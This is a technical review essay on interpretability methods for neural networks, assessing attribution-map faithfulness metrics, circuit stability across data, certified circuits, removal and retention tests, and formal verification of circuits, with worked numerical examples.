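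Blanking also affects some networks more than others. In Rieger and Hansen's tests, removing regions at random scored 50.1 on one network and 68.4 on another, a larger gap than between any two explanation methods on the same network. ConvNeXt's different scores may therefore reflect its response to blank patches rather than how trustworthy it is. Ahmad and colleagues report no random baseline that would settle this.

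### How reliable such measures are

Recent studies of attribution measures have found that the choice of filling can determine which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied deletion, a measure closely related to IROF that removes pixels instead of regions. They ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed substantially with the filling.

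They also proved that the problem exists for a simple weighted sum of pixels. If the test replaces removed pixels with zero, the best possible methods include Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion. If it adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, Saliency is among the best. Gradient × Input does well in the first case because removing a pixel subtracts its weight times its value from the sum, and the method computes that same product. A ranking can therefore reflect how closely a method's formula resembles the test.

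None of the existing fillings that Picard and colleagues tried removed the information while keeping the images natural. Software that paints in a plausible background may leave the evidence in place. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the software may replace that snow with more snow.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) use breast scans to show that the way patches are removed can change how good an attribution map looks. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, so lower scores are better. When they replaced the patches with black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random removal 0.355, which would suggest that Grad-CAM's maps are nearly worthless. When they made the transformer ignore the patches instead, the same maps scored 0.336 and random removal 0.512. The study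 used one medical task and a model that was right only 57% of the time, so the size of the difference may not carry over to photographs, but the result agrees with Picard and colleagues' findings.

Measures meant to test the same quality can also disagree completely. In Zhang and McMillan's *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), Integrated Gradients was the best method on ImageNet for deletion and the worst for insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. *DocXEval* (2026) found that two faithfulness measures had no correlation with the others when ranking explanations of document models. IROF is biased towards coarse maps. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), IROF rewards finding the right regions, while deletion rewards finding the few pixels that disturb the network most. A graph-based map that beats other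 maps on IROF might well lose to them on deletion, and Ahmad and colleagues report only IROF.

A more basic problem is that a map can control the output without matching the classifier's normal computation. Zhang and McMillan showed this by constructing maps only to maximise the insertion score. On ResNet50, these maps scored 0.849, against 0.563 for Grad-CAM. They then switched off the channels that had supported the original prediction and ran the insertion test again. The constructed maps kept 82% of their score, which showed that they had raised the class probability mostly through other channels. The other methods tested kept 38% to 46%, and switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing.

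This result weakens the case for any map based only on a removal score, including Ahmad and colleagues'. But it supports their broader approach, because only an intervention inside the network exposed the problem.

### The graph behind the map

Ahmad and colleagues could reply that the map is only a by-product of the graph, and that the graph also shows which units work together and gives an engineer units to switch off.

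The reply is fair, but neither the Lipschitz estimate nor IROF tests this advantage. The map depends directly on only two layers of the graph, those of the kept units and their kept parents. The example maps in the supplement come from the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet18 is the seventeenth on the main path. If the graph were wrong about every unit in the first fifteen layers, a map from the seventeenth would still be the same and have the same scores. High scores are therefore evidence for the choice of units in at most two layers.

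To find out whether that choice is a good one, an experimenter could keep the layer, the formula and the resolution fixed and change only how the units are chosen:

| Units in the rival map | What the graph-based map would show by winning |
|---|---|
| every channel in the layer | selecting units helps |
| the same number of random channels | the particular units matter |
| the most active channels | a unit's effect matters as well as its activity |
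| channels from another class's graph | the map depends on the class |

The comparison should also include Grad-CAM at the same layer and smoothed versions of the pixel-level maps. These tests would take little compute once the graphs exist, since none of them requires a new search.

All the rival maps from the table would have the same coarse resolution and a fixed or nearly fixed choice of units, so their Lipschitz estimates would probably be similar. If so, the stability in the original comparison would have little to do with causes. For IROF, the experimenter should add a random order and an edge detector, and repeat the test with a second way of filling removed regions, such as blending each one into its surroundings.

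Images with a known answer would be better still. Domeniconi and colleagues placed geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds and used the same backgrounds for every class, so only the shape indicated the class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, so it is reasonable to assume that a correct map highlights the shape. Average Drop, a widely used measure of faithfulness, agreed least with the known answers. It also gave similar scores to maps from real methods and a map with the same value at all but two pixels.

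If the graph-based maps beat maps made from random or merely active channels but only matched Grad-CAM, the interventions would have found the right units at this layer. However, an auditor who wanted a map could get an equally good one from Grad-CAM in seconds.

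## Does the same graph come back when data or settings change?

Grad-CAM can supply a heatmap, but an auditor still needs the graph to know which channels to inspect or switch off. The graph's list of channels is of little use if another batch of photographs would produce a different list.

Two attempts to find the same graph can differ in which images of the class the experimenter uses, how strongly they weaken each connection, any random choices the method makes, and the kind of image, such as blurred rather than sharp photographs. A graph may stay the same under one of these changes but not another, so a claim that a method is stable means little unless the researchers say what they varied.

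### Weaker and stronger interventions

Ahmad and colleagues ran their method 1,000 times on the networks larger than LeNet, weakening the connections by different factors between about 0.01 and 0.5. Between 98% and 100% of the units appeared in every run. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether the experimenter cuts the connections or only weakens them.

This check is useful because it makes it unlikely that the graph comes only from the unnatural signals that a complete cut produces. But the arithmetic of these networks makes such a result likely. As explained earlier, the factor can't affect the test in the last hidden layer. The same is true in earlier layers as long as no later unit switches on or off. Suppose a later unit receives 4 from the unit under test and 3 from the others, a total of 7. Cutting the connection lowers its signal by 4, and halving the weight lowers it by 2,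 half as much.

The factor matters only when the later unit reaches zero. If the other units contribute −3 instead of 3, the total is 1, and both cutting and halving reduce the signal to zero, a fall of 1 either way. A mixture of such images could push a borderline unit over the threshold at one strength but not at another. This rarely happened in the 1,000 runs. But by the same reasoning, a network with random weights would probably also return nearly the same "critical" units at every strength.

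All the runs used the same images and the same trained network, and new images could change the graph much more. In the earlier example, removing a unit lowers the score by 0.02, with a t-statistic of about −2 for 100 images. That is right at the cut-off, so the unit would enter about half of the graphs built from fresh samples, and two such graphs would both include it only about a quarter of the time. A unit with twice the effect would enter about 98% of them. Every kept unit also becomes a target for the layer below, so if a unit enters only one of two graphs, the method measures something slightly different in every lower layer.

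The threshold for keeping a part can also change the result. *CIRCUS* reports that changing the pruning threshold alone produces a different circuit in language models, and that there is no principled way to choose between the versions. Vi-CD's users also have to choose a threshold. *CIRCUS* builds the circuit at several thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive all of them. The resulting circuits were 28 times smaller than all the versions combined, but kept 86% of the full graph's causal influence.

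### Different images of the same class

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each class, each time on a different set of 128 photographs, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The Jaccard similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges each share 150 edges at a similarity of 0.6 and about 178 at 0.8. Two random circuits of that size would share about 20.

About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class, presumably counting only edges that appeared at least once. Edges leading out of attention heads were the least stable in both ViT-B and OpenCLIP, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs. This may be because ViT-B has 144 heads but only 12 MLPs, so a head is more likely than an MLP to have a close substitute.

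Żukowska and colleagues interpret the imperfect overlap as real redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping subgraphs can perform similar functions. They suggest treating the result of circuit discovery as a distribution over plausible circuits instead of the one true circuit. But the overlap also rose steadily as they increased the number of images from 8 to 128, so part of the disagreement is probably sampling error. The two explanations are compatible, because when several subgraphs perform similarly, small differences between samples can determine which one the search keeps.

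Larger samples would make that choice more consistent, but they wouldn't show that the chosen route is the only one. In the earlier example with a1 and a2, twenty runs that all tested a1 first would produce the same circuit, without a1. An investigator therefore has to vary the order of the tests as well as the images.

Comparing classes is also harder because circuits for the same class differ from run to run. Żukowska and colleagues therefore compared only the edges that appeared in all 20 runs for each class. Dog breeds still shared many more of these edges with each other than with unrelated classes, so chance variation in a single run does not explain the similarity between related classes.

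### Different circuits for one mechanism

If different circuits for a class do similar work, a circuit found on one set of images should perform just as well on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar test on five language models, using ACDC, the algorithm that Vi-CD adapts. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a meaningless sequence. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches on fresh data of the same kind. Yet across the five models, the circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on another search's data as on the data used to find them.

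The researchers also searched for circuits separately with rare and common words. The circuits overlapped slightly less between these groups than within them, which could suggest that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. To check, they took the edges found only in one group's circuits and added them to the edges that all the groups shared. The added edges improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. They helped with copying in general, so the difference in structure was poor evidence of a difference in mechanism.

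The tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. In small transformers that had learned two different rules, the same procedure found circuits that differed in their edges and behaviour. However, the procedure can't detect specialisation inside a component, such as a head that handles rare and common words differently.

The result may not carry over fully to image classifiers, but the same test would take little compute for Vi-CD. Finding a circuit takes about 250,000 runs of the network, while testing it on another 128 pairs of images takes a few hundred.

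Overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the network. In the language models, the average overlap between two searches fell from 0.80 in the smallest model, with 1,324 possible edges, to 0.39 in the largest, with 80,581. The models differ in other ways too, but more edges should mean more routes that can replace each other. Vi-CD's overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 comes from a simplified graph with 2,041 edges, and it might well be lower on the full graph with 11,611.

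*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. In its experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Deleting images and counting votes

Anani and colleagues turn this kind of voting into a method with a mathematical guarantee, called Certified Circuits. It works with any method that takes a set of images and returns a list of units or edges. For image classifiers, they used the procedure described earlier, which scores every channel and keeps the same top fraction in each layer. The steps are:

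1. Collect images of one class. They used 50 from ImageNet's validation set.
2. Delete each image with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
3. Find a circuit from the remaining images.
4. Repeat with new random deletions, 1,000 times in all, and count how often each channel enters the circuit.
5. Include a channel if its share of the votes is reliably above 95%, and exclude it if its share is reliably below 5%. Otherwise abstain.

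When the method abstains on a channel, it leaves that channel out of the final circuit. For "African crocodile", for example, it kept a channel that responds to teeth but abstained on one that responds to birds.

The word "reliably" makes the rule stricter, because the 1,000 runs are only a sample of all possible deletions. The method therefore tests each channel statistically, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of channels. ResNet-101 has 3,840 channels, and Anani and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of any wrong decision, so a channel needs at least 982 of the 1,000 votes.

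Because the deletions are random, certifying the same 50 images twice could give two different circuits. Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times for each of 100 classes, and the average overlap between two circuits was 0.973. Even for the ten least stable classes, it stayed above 0.95. The ordinary procedure makes no random choices once the images are fixed, so this result shows only that certification adds very little randomness of its own.

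#### Size and running time

Abstaining makes the circuits smaller. With channels chosen by relevance, the best certified circuits for ResNet-101 on ImageNet contained 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the best ordinary circuits, and were also more accurate. With the other two scores, average activation and rank, the best certified circuits contained 50% and 59% of the channels, again compared with 70%. Even the smallest of these circuits has about 1,300 channels, far too many for someone to examine one by one.

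Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as finding one ordinary circuit (2.42 seconds instead of 1.01). The ordinary procedure scores each image separately, so the computer can calculate the scores once, store them and average a different selection for each vote. Without stored scores, the 1,000 runs took about 1,000 times as long as one.

The shortcut doesn't work for Vi-CD, because each of its decisions depends on the edges it has already removed. Every vote would need a new search. Deleting 60% of its 128 images would leave about 51, and 1,000 searches of 2,041 edges each on those images would take about 100 million runs of the network. The shortcut would work for only part of Ahmad and colleagues' method. An experimenter could store each image's effects for the last hidden layer, but the targets in lower layers depend on which units the method keeps above them.

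### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns edits to the set of images, where an edit means adding, removing or replacing one image. The number of edits it covers is the certified radius,

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where τ is the voting threshold, p is the deletion rate and the brackets mean rounding down.

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces r images. With probability p^r, a run deletes all of them, and the change then makes no difference. The edits can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the runs. A channel that had more than τ of the votes keeps more than τ − (1 − p^r), so it is sure to keep its majority if

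p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ.

Taking logarithms gives the radius. For the default setting, with τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6,

log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17,

which rounds down to 1. A replaced image survives in 40% of the runs, so a channel with over 95% of the votes keeps over 55% whatever the new image shows. With two replaced images, the share could fall to about 31%.

Covering five edits would take a deletion rate of at least 0.888, because 0.55 to the power of 1/5 is about 0.887. Each run would then have fewer than six of the 50 images. The table shows how quickly the supply of images becomes a problem with τ still at 0.95:

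| Edits covered | Deletion rate needed | Average number left from 50 images | Images needed to leave 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 12.9 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.888 | 5.6 | 179 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 2.9 | 345 |

Anani and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. With 50 images, circuits certified for 11 or 59 edits were noticeably less accurate, because each run had about three images or fewer. Beyond about three edits, the share of channels with abstentions rose towards 50% to 75%. With 1,000 images, far more than the validation set has for any class, even the circuits certified for 59 edits were more accurate than the ordinary ones.

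The guarantee is also weaker than the theorem's wording suggests. The theorem says that every certified decision stays the same after an edit, but the proof only shows that the channel keeps its majority. A channel whose share of the vote falls from 96% to 56% still has a majority, but the method would now abstain on it and leave it out of the circuit. An edit could also add a channel the method had abstained on, since the proof doesn't cover those channels. So the reported circuit can change after a single edit, although a channel can't go directly from certified inclusion to certified exclusion.

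*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* presents algorithms for finding circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee covers changes to an image, not changes to the dataset. Anani and colleagues say the only other formal guarantees they know of for circuit discovery apply to small networks and small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### New kinds of image

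One edit in 50 images is a very small change, and no guarantee covers a switch to a different collection. Anani and colleagues tested such a switch by finding circuits on ImageNet, searching again on four other collections and measuring the overlap. One shows objects in unusual surroundings, poses and weather, another contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and a third contains blurred images. On these three, the certified circuits had a higher median overlap than the ordinary ones and varied less between classes.

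The fourth collection, ImageNet-O, was the exception, and its overlaps varied widely for both kinds of circuit. Its photographs show objects outside ImageNet's categories, so there is less reason to expect the same circuit to come back.

Anani and colleagues conclude that certified circuits return to a common core of channels that represents the object. The direction of the result makes sense, because channels that win nearly every vote probably score well above the cut-off, so a change of images is less likely to push them below it. But the comparison used the circuit size at which certification improved accuracy most, which may favor the certified circuits. The overlap expected by chance also rises with circuit size. Two random circuits would have an overlap of 0.54 if each contained 70% of the channels, but only 0.20 if each contained 34%. A test against random circuits of the same size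 would show how much of the overlap reflects the class.

### Finding the same mistake every time

Repeating a search on different sets of images can remove errors that vary between sets, but not an error that most of the images share. Suppose 45 of the 50 freight car images show graffiti and the classifier uses it. A run with 20 images will include about 18 with graffiti, so the graffiti channel will probably enter the circuit in nearly every run and receive a certificate, just like the wheel channel.

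Anani and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept" rather than artefacts of the dataset. The proof covers how the votes change when someone edits the images, not which feature a channel responds to or whether that feature defines the class.

A method can also leave out the same thing every time. Vi-CD discards edges that respond only to the background, so 20 circuits for huskies could agree closely and all leave out the edges that respond to snow, even if the classifier relies heavily on snow.

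Certification can leave out channels that respond to rare cues. Suppose only three of the 50 freight car images contain graffiti. Each run deletes an image with probability 0.6, so it deletes all three with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. Even if the graffiti channel enters the circuit whenever at least one of the three remains, it gets only about 78% of the votes. That is too few, so the method abstains and the channel is left out of the circuit, although the classifier still responds to graffiti. Auditors who use certified circuits should therefore also check the channels on which the method abstained, starting with those that came closest to inclusion.

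## Does the graph match what the classifier computes?

A graph can be stable across runs and still be wrong, for example if every run omits the route through which the classifier responds to graffiti. Two tests can show whether a graph accounts for the classifier's behaviour. In the removal test, an investigator switches off the units in the graph and checks whether the classifier stops recognising the class. In the retention test, the investigator switches off all the other units and checks whether the classifier still recognises it.

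Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put both tests on the same scale for language models:

removal effect = (Y(all) − Y(rest)) / (Y(all) − Y(none)),

retention = (Y(graph) − Y(none)) / (Y(all) − Y(none)),

where Y is the average output when every part works normally, when only the graph does, when only the rest of the network does, or when nothing does. A graph that contains everything relevant scores 1 on both.

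In the worked example, the class score is 3h + 2a4 − a3 = 7. Cutting one unit at a time identifies h and a4 but misses a1 and a2, which feed h. Removing h and a4 lowers the score from 7 to −1, a removal effect of 8/7, or 1.14. With only h and a4 in place, h receives no signal and the score is 2, so retention is 2/7, or 0.29. The graph therefore passes the removal test but fails the retention test. Ahmad and colleagues' method would produce this graph, and they report only a removal test.

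### Removing the graph

For ten ImageNet classes, Ahmad and colleagues ranked the critical units in each layer by their effect on the class score. They then masked the top-ranked units in every layer and measured accuracy on test images of that class. Masking fewer than 20% of the critical units sharply reduced average accuracy in all four networks, and the drop was clearest in the smaller networks, such as ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

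If these graphs keep about one unit in seven, as LeNet's do, 20% of the critical units is only about 3% of the network. Ahmad and colleagues don't report the effect of masking other units, though. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, so almost any damage that ruins the network will also ruin its accuracy on zebras. The test needs a control that masks the same number of random units in each layer. A stricter control would mask the most active units, which may be important for every class. If accuracy fell just as fast with those units masked, the interventions would have added nothing to a list of active units.

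Even a graph that beats both controls may consist of units that many classes share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, removal effect on the target) − average of max(0, removal effect on each other task).

The same formula works for classes. Suppose removing one zebra graph has an effect of 0.9 on zebras, 0.8 on horses and 0.7 on freight cars. Its net score is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, where 0.75 is the mean effect on the other two classes. A second graph with effects of 0.7, 0.1 and 0 scores 0.65. The first graph would look better in Ahmad and colleagues' test, although the second is more specific to zebras.

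A small drop is also hard to interpret, because other units may compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2-small's circuit for completing sentences with names. Disrupting the main group of heads lowered the correct name's lead by 0.14, while disrupting their backups lowered it by 0.74. When the researchers also held various later heads at their normal values to prevent compensation, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. The same precaution would help in an image classifier if a later unit becomes active only after an earlier one is removed. It would not help with a1 and a2, because a2 sends the same signal whether or not a1 is present.

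### Keeping only the graph

Anani and colleagues ran the retention test on their certified circuits in ResNet-101. For each circuit, they set every channel outside the circuit to zero and used only images of the circuit's class. The table gives the accuracy averaged over classes, at the best circuit size for each collection.

| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
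| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV (unusual surroundings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The ImageNet row tests the circuits on the same 50 images per class that produced them. The ImageNet-A row doesn't reuse those images, and its gain is far larger, too large for the circuits to be doing what the network does. If a circuit is right on 94% of the images and the network on 7%, they must give different answers on at least 87%.

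Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, which makes the high scores less surprising. A subnetwork that always predicted "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, and a set of 100 such subnetworks, one for each class, would have an average accuracy of 100%. Zeroing channels can easily produce a constant prediction. If every channel in the last group of layers is zero, the logits equal the constants in the final layer, so the network makes the same prediction for every image.

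A circuit can favour its class in this way without ignoring the image completely. Take a classifier with three channels, for a four-legged body (B), stripes (S) and a plain coat (P), where

zebra = 2B + 2S and horse = B + 3P.

A zebra circuit that keeps B and S but drops P gives these scores:

| Photograph | B, S, P | Network: zebra, horse | Circuit: zebra, horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear zebra | 2, 2, 0 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
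| zebra at dusk | 2, 1, 1.5 | 6, 6.5 | 6, 2 |
| horse | 2, 0, 2 | 4, 8 | 4, 2 |

The circuit labels both zebra pictures correctly, while the network gets only one of them right. But the circuit also labels the horse a zebra, a mistake the network doesn't make. Each is therefore right on two of the three pictures, but they give the same label on only one.

ImageNet-O provides some evidence that the certified circuits behave like this. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as a collection of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. None of the 1,000 classes is right for these photographs, and Anani and colleagues don't say which one they counted as correct. It was presumably the class the ResNet-50 chose, since ResNet-101, a similar network, scores 81%. If so, the circuits' score of 98% means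 that, on photographs that don't show their class, they predict it even more often than the whole network does.

#### The authors' explanation

Anani and colleagues argue that the unstable channels were harmful, and that removing them leaves a circuit closer to the real concept. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the excluded channels respond to hands and wrists. The certified circuits were also much more accurate than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so averaging over many runs doesn't explain the whole gain.

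Removing channels for hands and wrists may well help, but the same results would follow if the method mainly kept channels that push the network towards the class and removed those that support other classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-A is 94% when the method scores channels by relevance, which estimates a channel's effect on the output, but only 36% with average activation and 28% with rank. All three versions remove unstable channels, so stability alone can't explain the 94%. In a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

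The paper's appendices cover other scoring methods, larger certified radii and repeated runs, but they include no tests of a circuit on images from classes other than its own. Such a test would measure how often the crocodile circuit predicts "crocodile" for images without one. Running all 100 circuits on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take five million runs, about as many as Vi-CD needs to find 20 circuits.

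### Doing the task or behaving like the classifier

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for language models, point out that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want a circuit that does the task well, while others want one that behaves like the model. The benchmark measures the two separately. Both measures start from

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

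where m is the right answer's lead over a wrong one. They calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and plot it against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

At a given size, a circuit with f = 1.5 contributes more to CPR than one with f = 0.9, but it is worse for CMD because it is further from the full model's value of 1 (0.5 away rather than 0.1). Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD when the aim is to explain everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour. An auditor therefore needs CMD, since a circuit that corrects the classifier's mistakes can't explain them. If we use accuracy as m and assume that an empty network scores 0.1%, the certified circuits have an f of about 1.2 on ImageNet and about 14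 on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A result would improve the circuits' CPR but make their CMD much worse.

Żukowska and colleagues also count a circuit as faithful even if it performs much better than the model, because their definition limits only how much worse it can perform. This matters less for Vi-CD, because they use only images that the full model classifies correctly, so no circuit can outperform the model.

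Because f compares averages, it can also hide disagreements on single images. If the network's leads on two images are 2 and 4, and the circuit's are 4 and 2, then f is 1 even though the circuit is off by 2 on each image. Shi and colleagues avoid this by comparing the circuit with the network on each example before averaging. For a classifier, the comparison should cover the scores of all classes, and the test set should include images of other classes and images the classifier gets wrong.

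A circuit could pass even that test and still be incomplete. As a further check, Hanna and colleagues describe making the same random ablations in the circuit and in the whole model to see whether the two still behave alike. This could show that the freight-car circuit without the graffiti route is incomplete. Missing parts are common even in well-studied cases. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, no single combination of search method and measure recovers all the attention heads in the known circuit for completing names.

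### Signals outside the normal range

Both tests also depend on what replaces the missing signals. After a convolution, a ResNet normally subtracts the signal's average from training and divides by its standard deviation. A channel that usually receives about 10, give or take 2, might receive only 4 when two thirds of the channels below it are set to zero. The network then computes (4 − 10)/2 = −3 and replaces this negative value with zero, so the channel outputs zero whatever the picture shows, even though it belongs to the circuit. If the channel supports a rival class, zeroing it raises accuracy on the target class for a reason unrelated to crocodiles.

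| Replacement | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| zero | simple, and needs no other images | can push later signals far below their usual level |
| average | keeps the usual level | no real image may produce all the averages together |
| signal from another image | the unit really takes this value | may not fit the signals that the circuit keeps |

Mueller and colleagues prefer signals from another image for the reason given in the table. Vi-CD also uses them, but Anani and colleagues' vision tests use only zeros. Repeating those tests with averages and with signals from other images would show how much of the 95% depends on unfamiliar signals. In removal tests, the random control partly accounts for the effect of unfamiliar signals, since masking random units creates them too.

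### Proofs over a range of images

Whatever the replacement, a test on sampled images can miss a failure between the samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan address this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 conference paper, by proving that a circuit stays close to the network on every image in a continuous range. They call a circuit input-robust if

|network's score − circuit's score| ≤ δ

for every image in which each pixel differs by at most ε from one of the sampled images, with the units outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero.

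The proofs come from a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. Verifiers normally take one network, so Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same image. For ten classes, the pair has 20 outputs, and the verifier checks whether the two scores for the correct class can differ by more than δ.

A small example shows why the shared input matters. The network computes max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and the circuit keeps only the first term. At the sampled input x = 1, both give 1. For x between 0.8 and 1.2, the network's output lies between 0.8 and 1.4 and the circuit's between 0.8 and 1.2. These ranges alone allow a gap of up to 0.6, but when both receive the same x, the gap is max(0, x − 1), which is at most 0.2. The circuit therefore passes with δ = 0.3 but fails with δ = 0.1, even though the two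 outputs are equal at the sampled input.

#### How often sampled circuits fail

The search goes through the units once, from the last layer to the first, and removes each one if the circuit still passes without it. Hadad and colleagues ran one version that checked only the sampled images and another that required a proof at every step. They built each circuit from three images of one class, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images used to estimate a number for steering an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet).

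| Images | Units in the network | Kept after sampling | Sampled circuits that failed | Kept with proofs | Minutes per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 80.8% | 15.8 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 53.5% | 19.2 | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 72.4% | 29.6 | 17 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 90.5% | 6.8 | 3 |

The sampled search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed. On MNIST, a sampled circuit missed an average of about four neurons that were in the proved circuit and included fewer than one that was not. The changes to the images were tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the limit for traffic signs (ε = 0.001) is less than one step on the 256-step scale of ordinary image files.

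A circuit fails here if the correct class's score can differ by more than δ, which was 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit that fails may still give the right answer. When Hadad and colleagues instead required MNIST circuits to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 27% of the sampled circuits failed.

Comparing only the correct class's score can also miss disagreements between the circuit and the network. In the zebra example, their zebra scores are equal on all three photographs, but they give different answers on two. For MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that required all ten scores to stay within 4 points of the network's. The proved circuits then kept 28.1 of the 34 neurons instead of 15.8. Part of the increase probably comes from the other nine output neurons, which a circuit can omit when only one score is tested. Even so,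 a circuit that matches all the network's scores may have to contain most of the network.

#### A range of replacement values

The second guarantee fixes the circuit's input image and varies the signals of the units outside the circuit. The verifier copies these signals from the full network as it processes a separate image, which can vary within a small range. A circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's normal output on the fixed image for all the signals that this range can produce.

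Hadad and colleagues used the guarantee to check circuits they had found with zeros or averages. With zeros, 58.0% of the circuits passed on MNIST, 46.4% on CIFAR-10 and 38.0% on traffic signs. With averages, the figures were 55.7%, 33.3% and 40.5%. Neither choice was reliably better. The CIFAR-10 figures leave out the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time, and those circuits kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network.

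The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because the replacement signals come from images almost identical to the original, so the units outside the circuit still carry nearly all their usual information about the picture. If the range included only the original image, every unit would have its normal signal and an empty circuit would pass. Similarly, one search in an experiment that combined both guarantees returned a circuit with no units, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. The range would have to include pictures without the zebra to show that a circuit recognises a zebra by itself.

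#### The limit on size

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Their largest network has 72 filters, while a ResNet-50 has 22,720. At the CIFAR-10 speed of about 41 seconds per filter, one circuit for a ResNet-50 would take 11 days, assuming each proof is no harder than in the small network. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Transformers present further difficulties. For now, these proofs are useful mainly for checking search methods on small networks.

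### What "smallest" means

Researchers often describe a circuit as minimal, but the word can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a toy network built from XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six parts. Since v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 is always 0, the output is x2. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 for every input.

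| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular part breaks it | all six parts |
| locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

The circuit of v1 to v5, which the paper gives as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its parts changes the output. The full network is a better example. It is quasi-minimal because removing v1 breaks it, but not locally minimal because removing v6 does no harm. Testing parts one at a time can also miss a smaller circuit that works. Removing any single part from the circuit of v1, v2 and v3 breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is enough.

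Stronger forms of minimality take more tests. For 72 filters, a search that repeatedly halves the list finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about seven tests. Going through the list repeatedly until no filter can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take 2,628 tests. Vi-CD goes through its edges only once. Removing a later edge can make an earlier one unnecessary, so Vi-CD doesn't guarantee even local minimality.

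A single pass guarantees subset-minimality if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network breaks this condition, because v1 is faithful alone but not together with v2. One-class accuracy also breaks it, because if "faithful" meant at least 90% accuracy on the class, the certified ImageNet circuits would qualify on average and the whole network, at 78%, would not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if three requirements are met: a circuit must have both of their guarantees, the range for replacement signals must include the range for inputs, and any mixture of possible signals must itself be possible. A unit added back to the circuit then only takes values that the proof already covered. The last requirement is hard to meet, because signals from two different images may never occur together in a real network.

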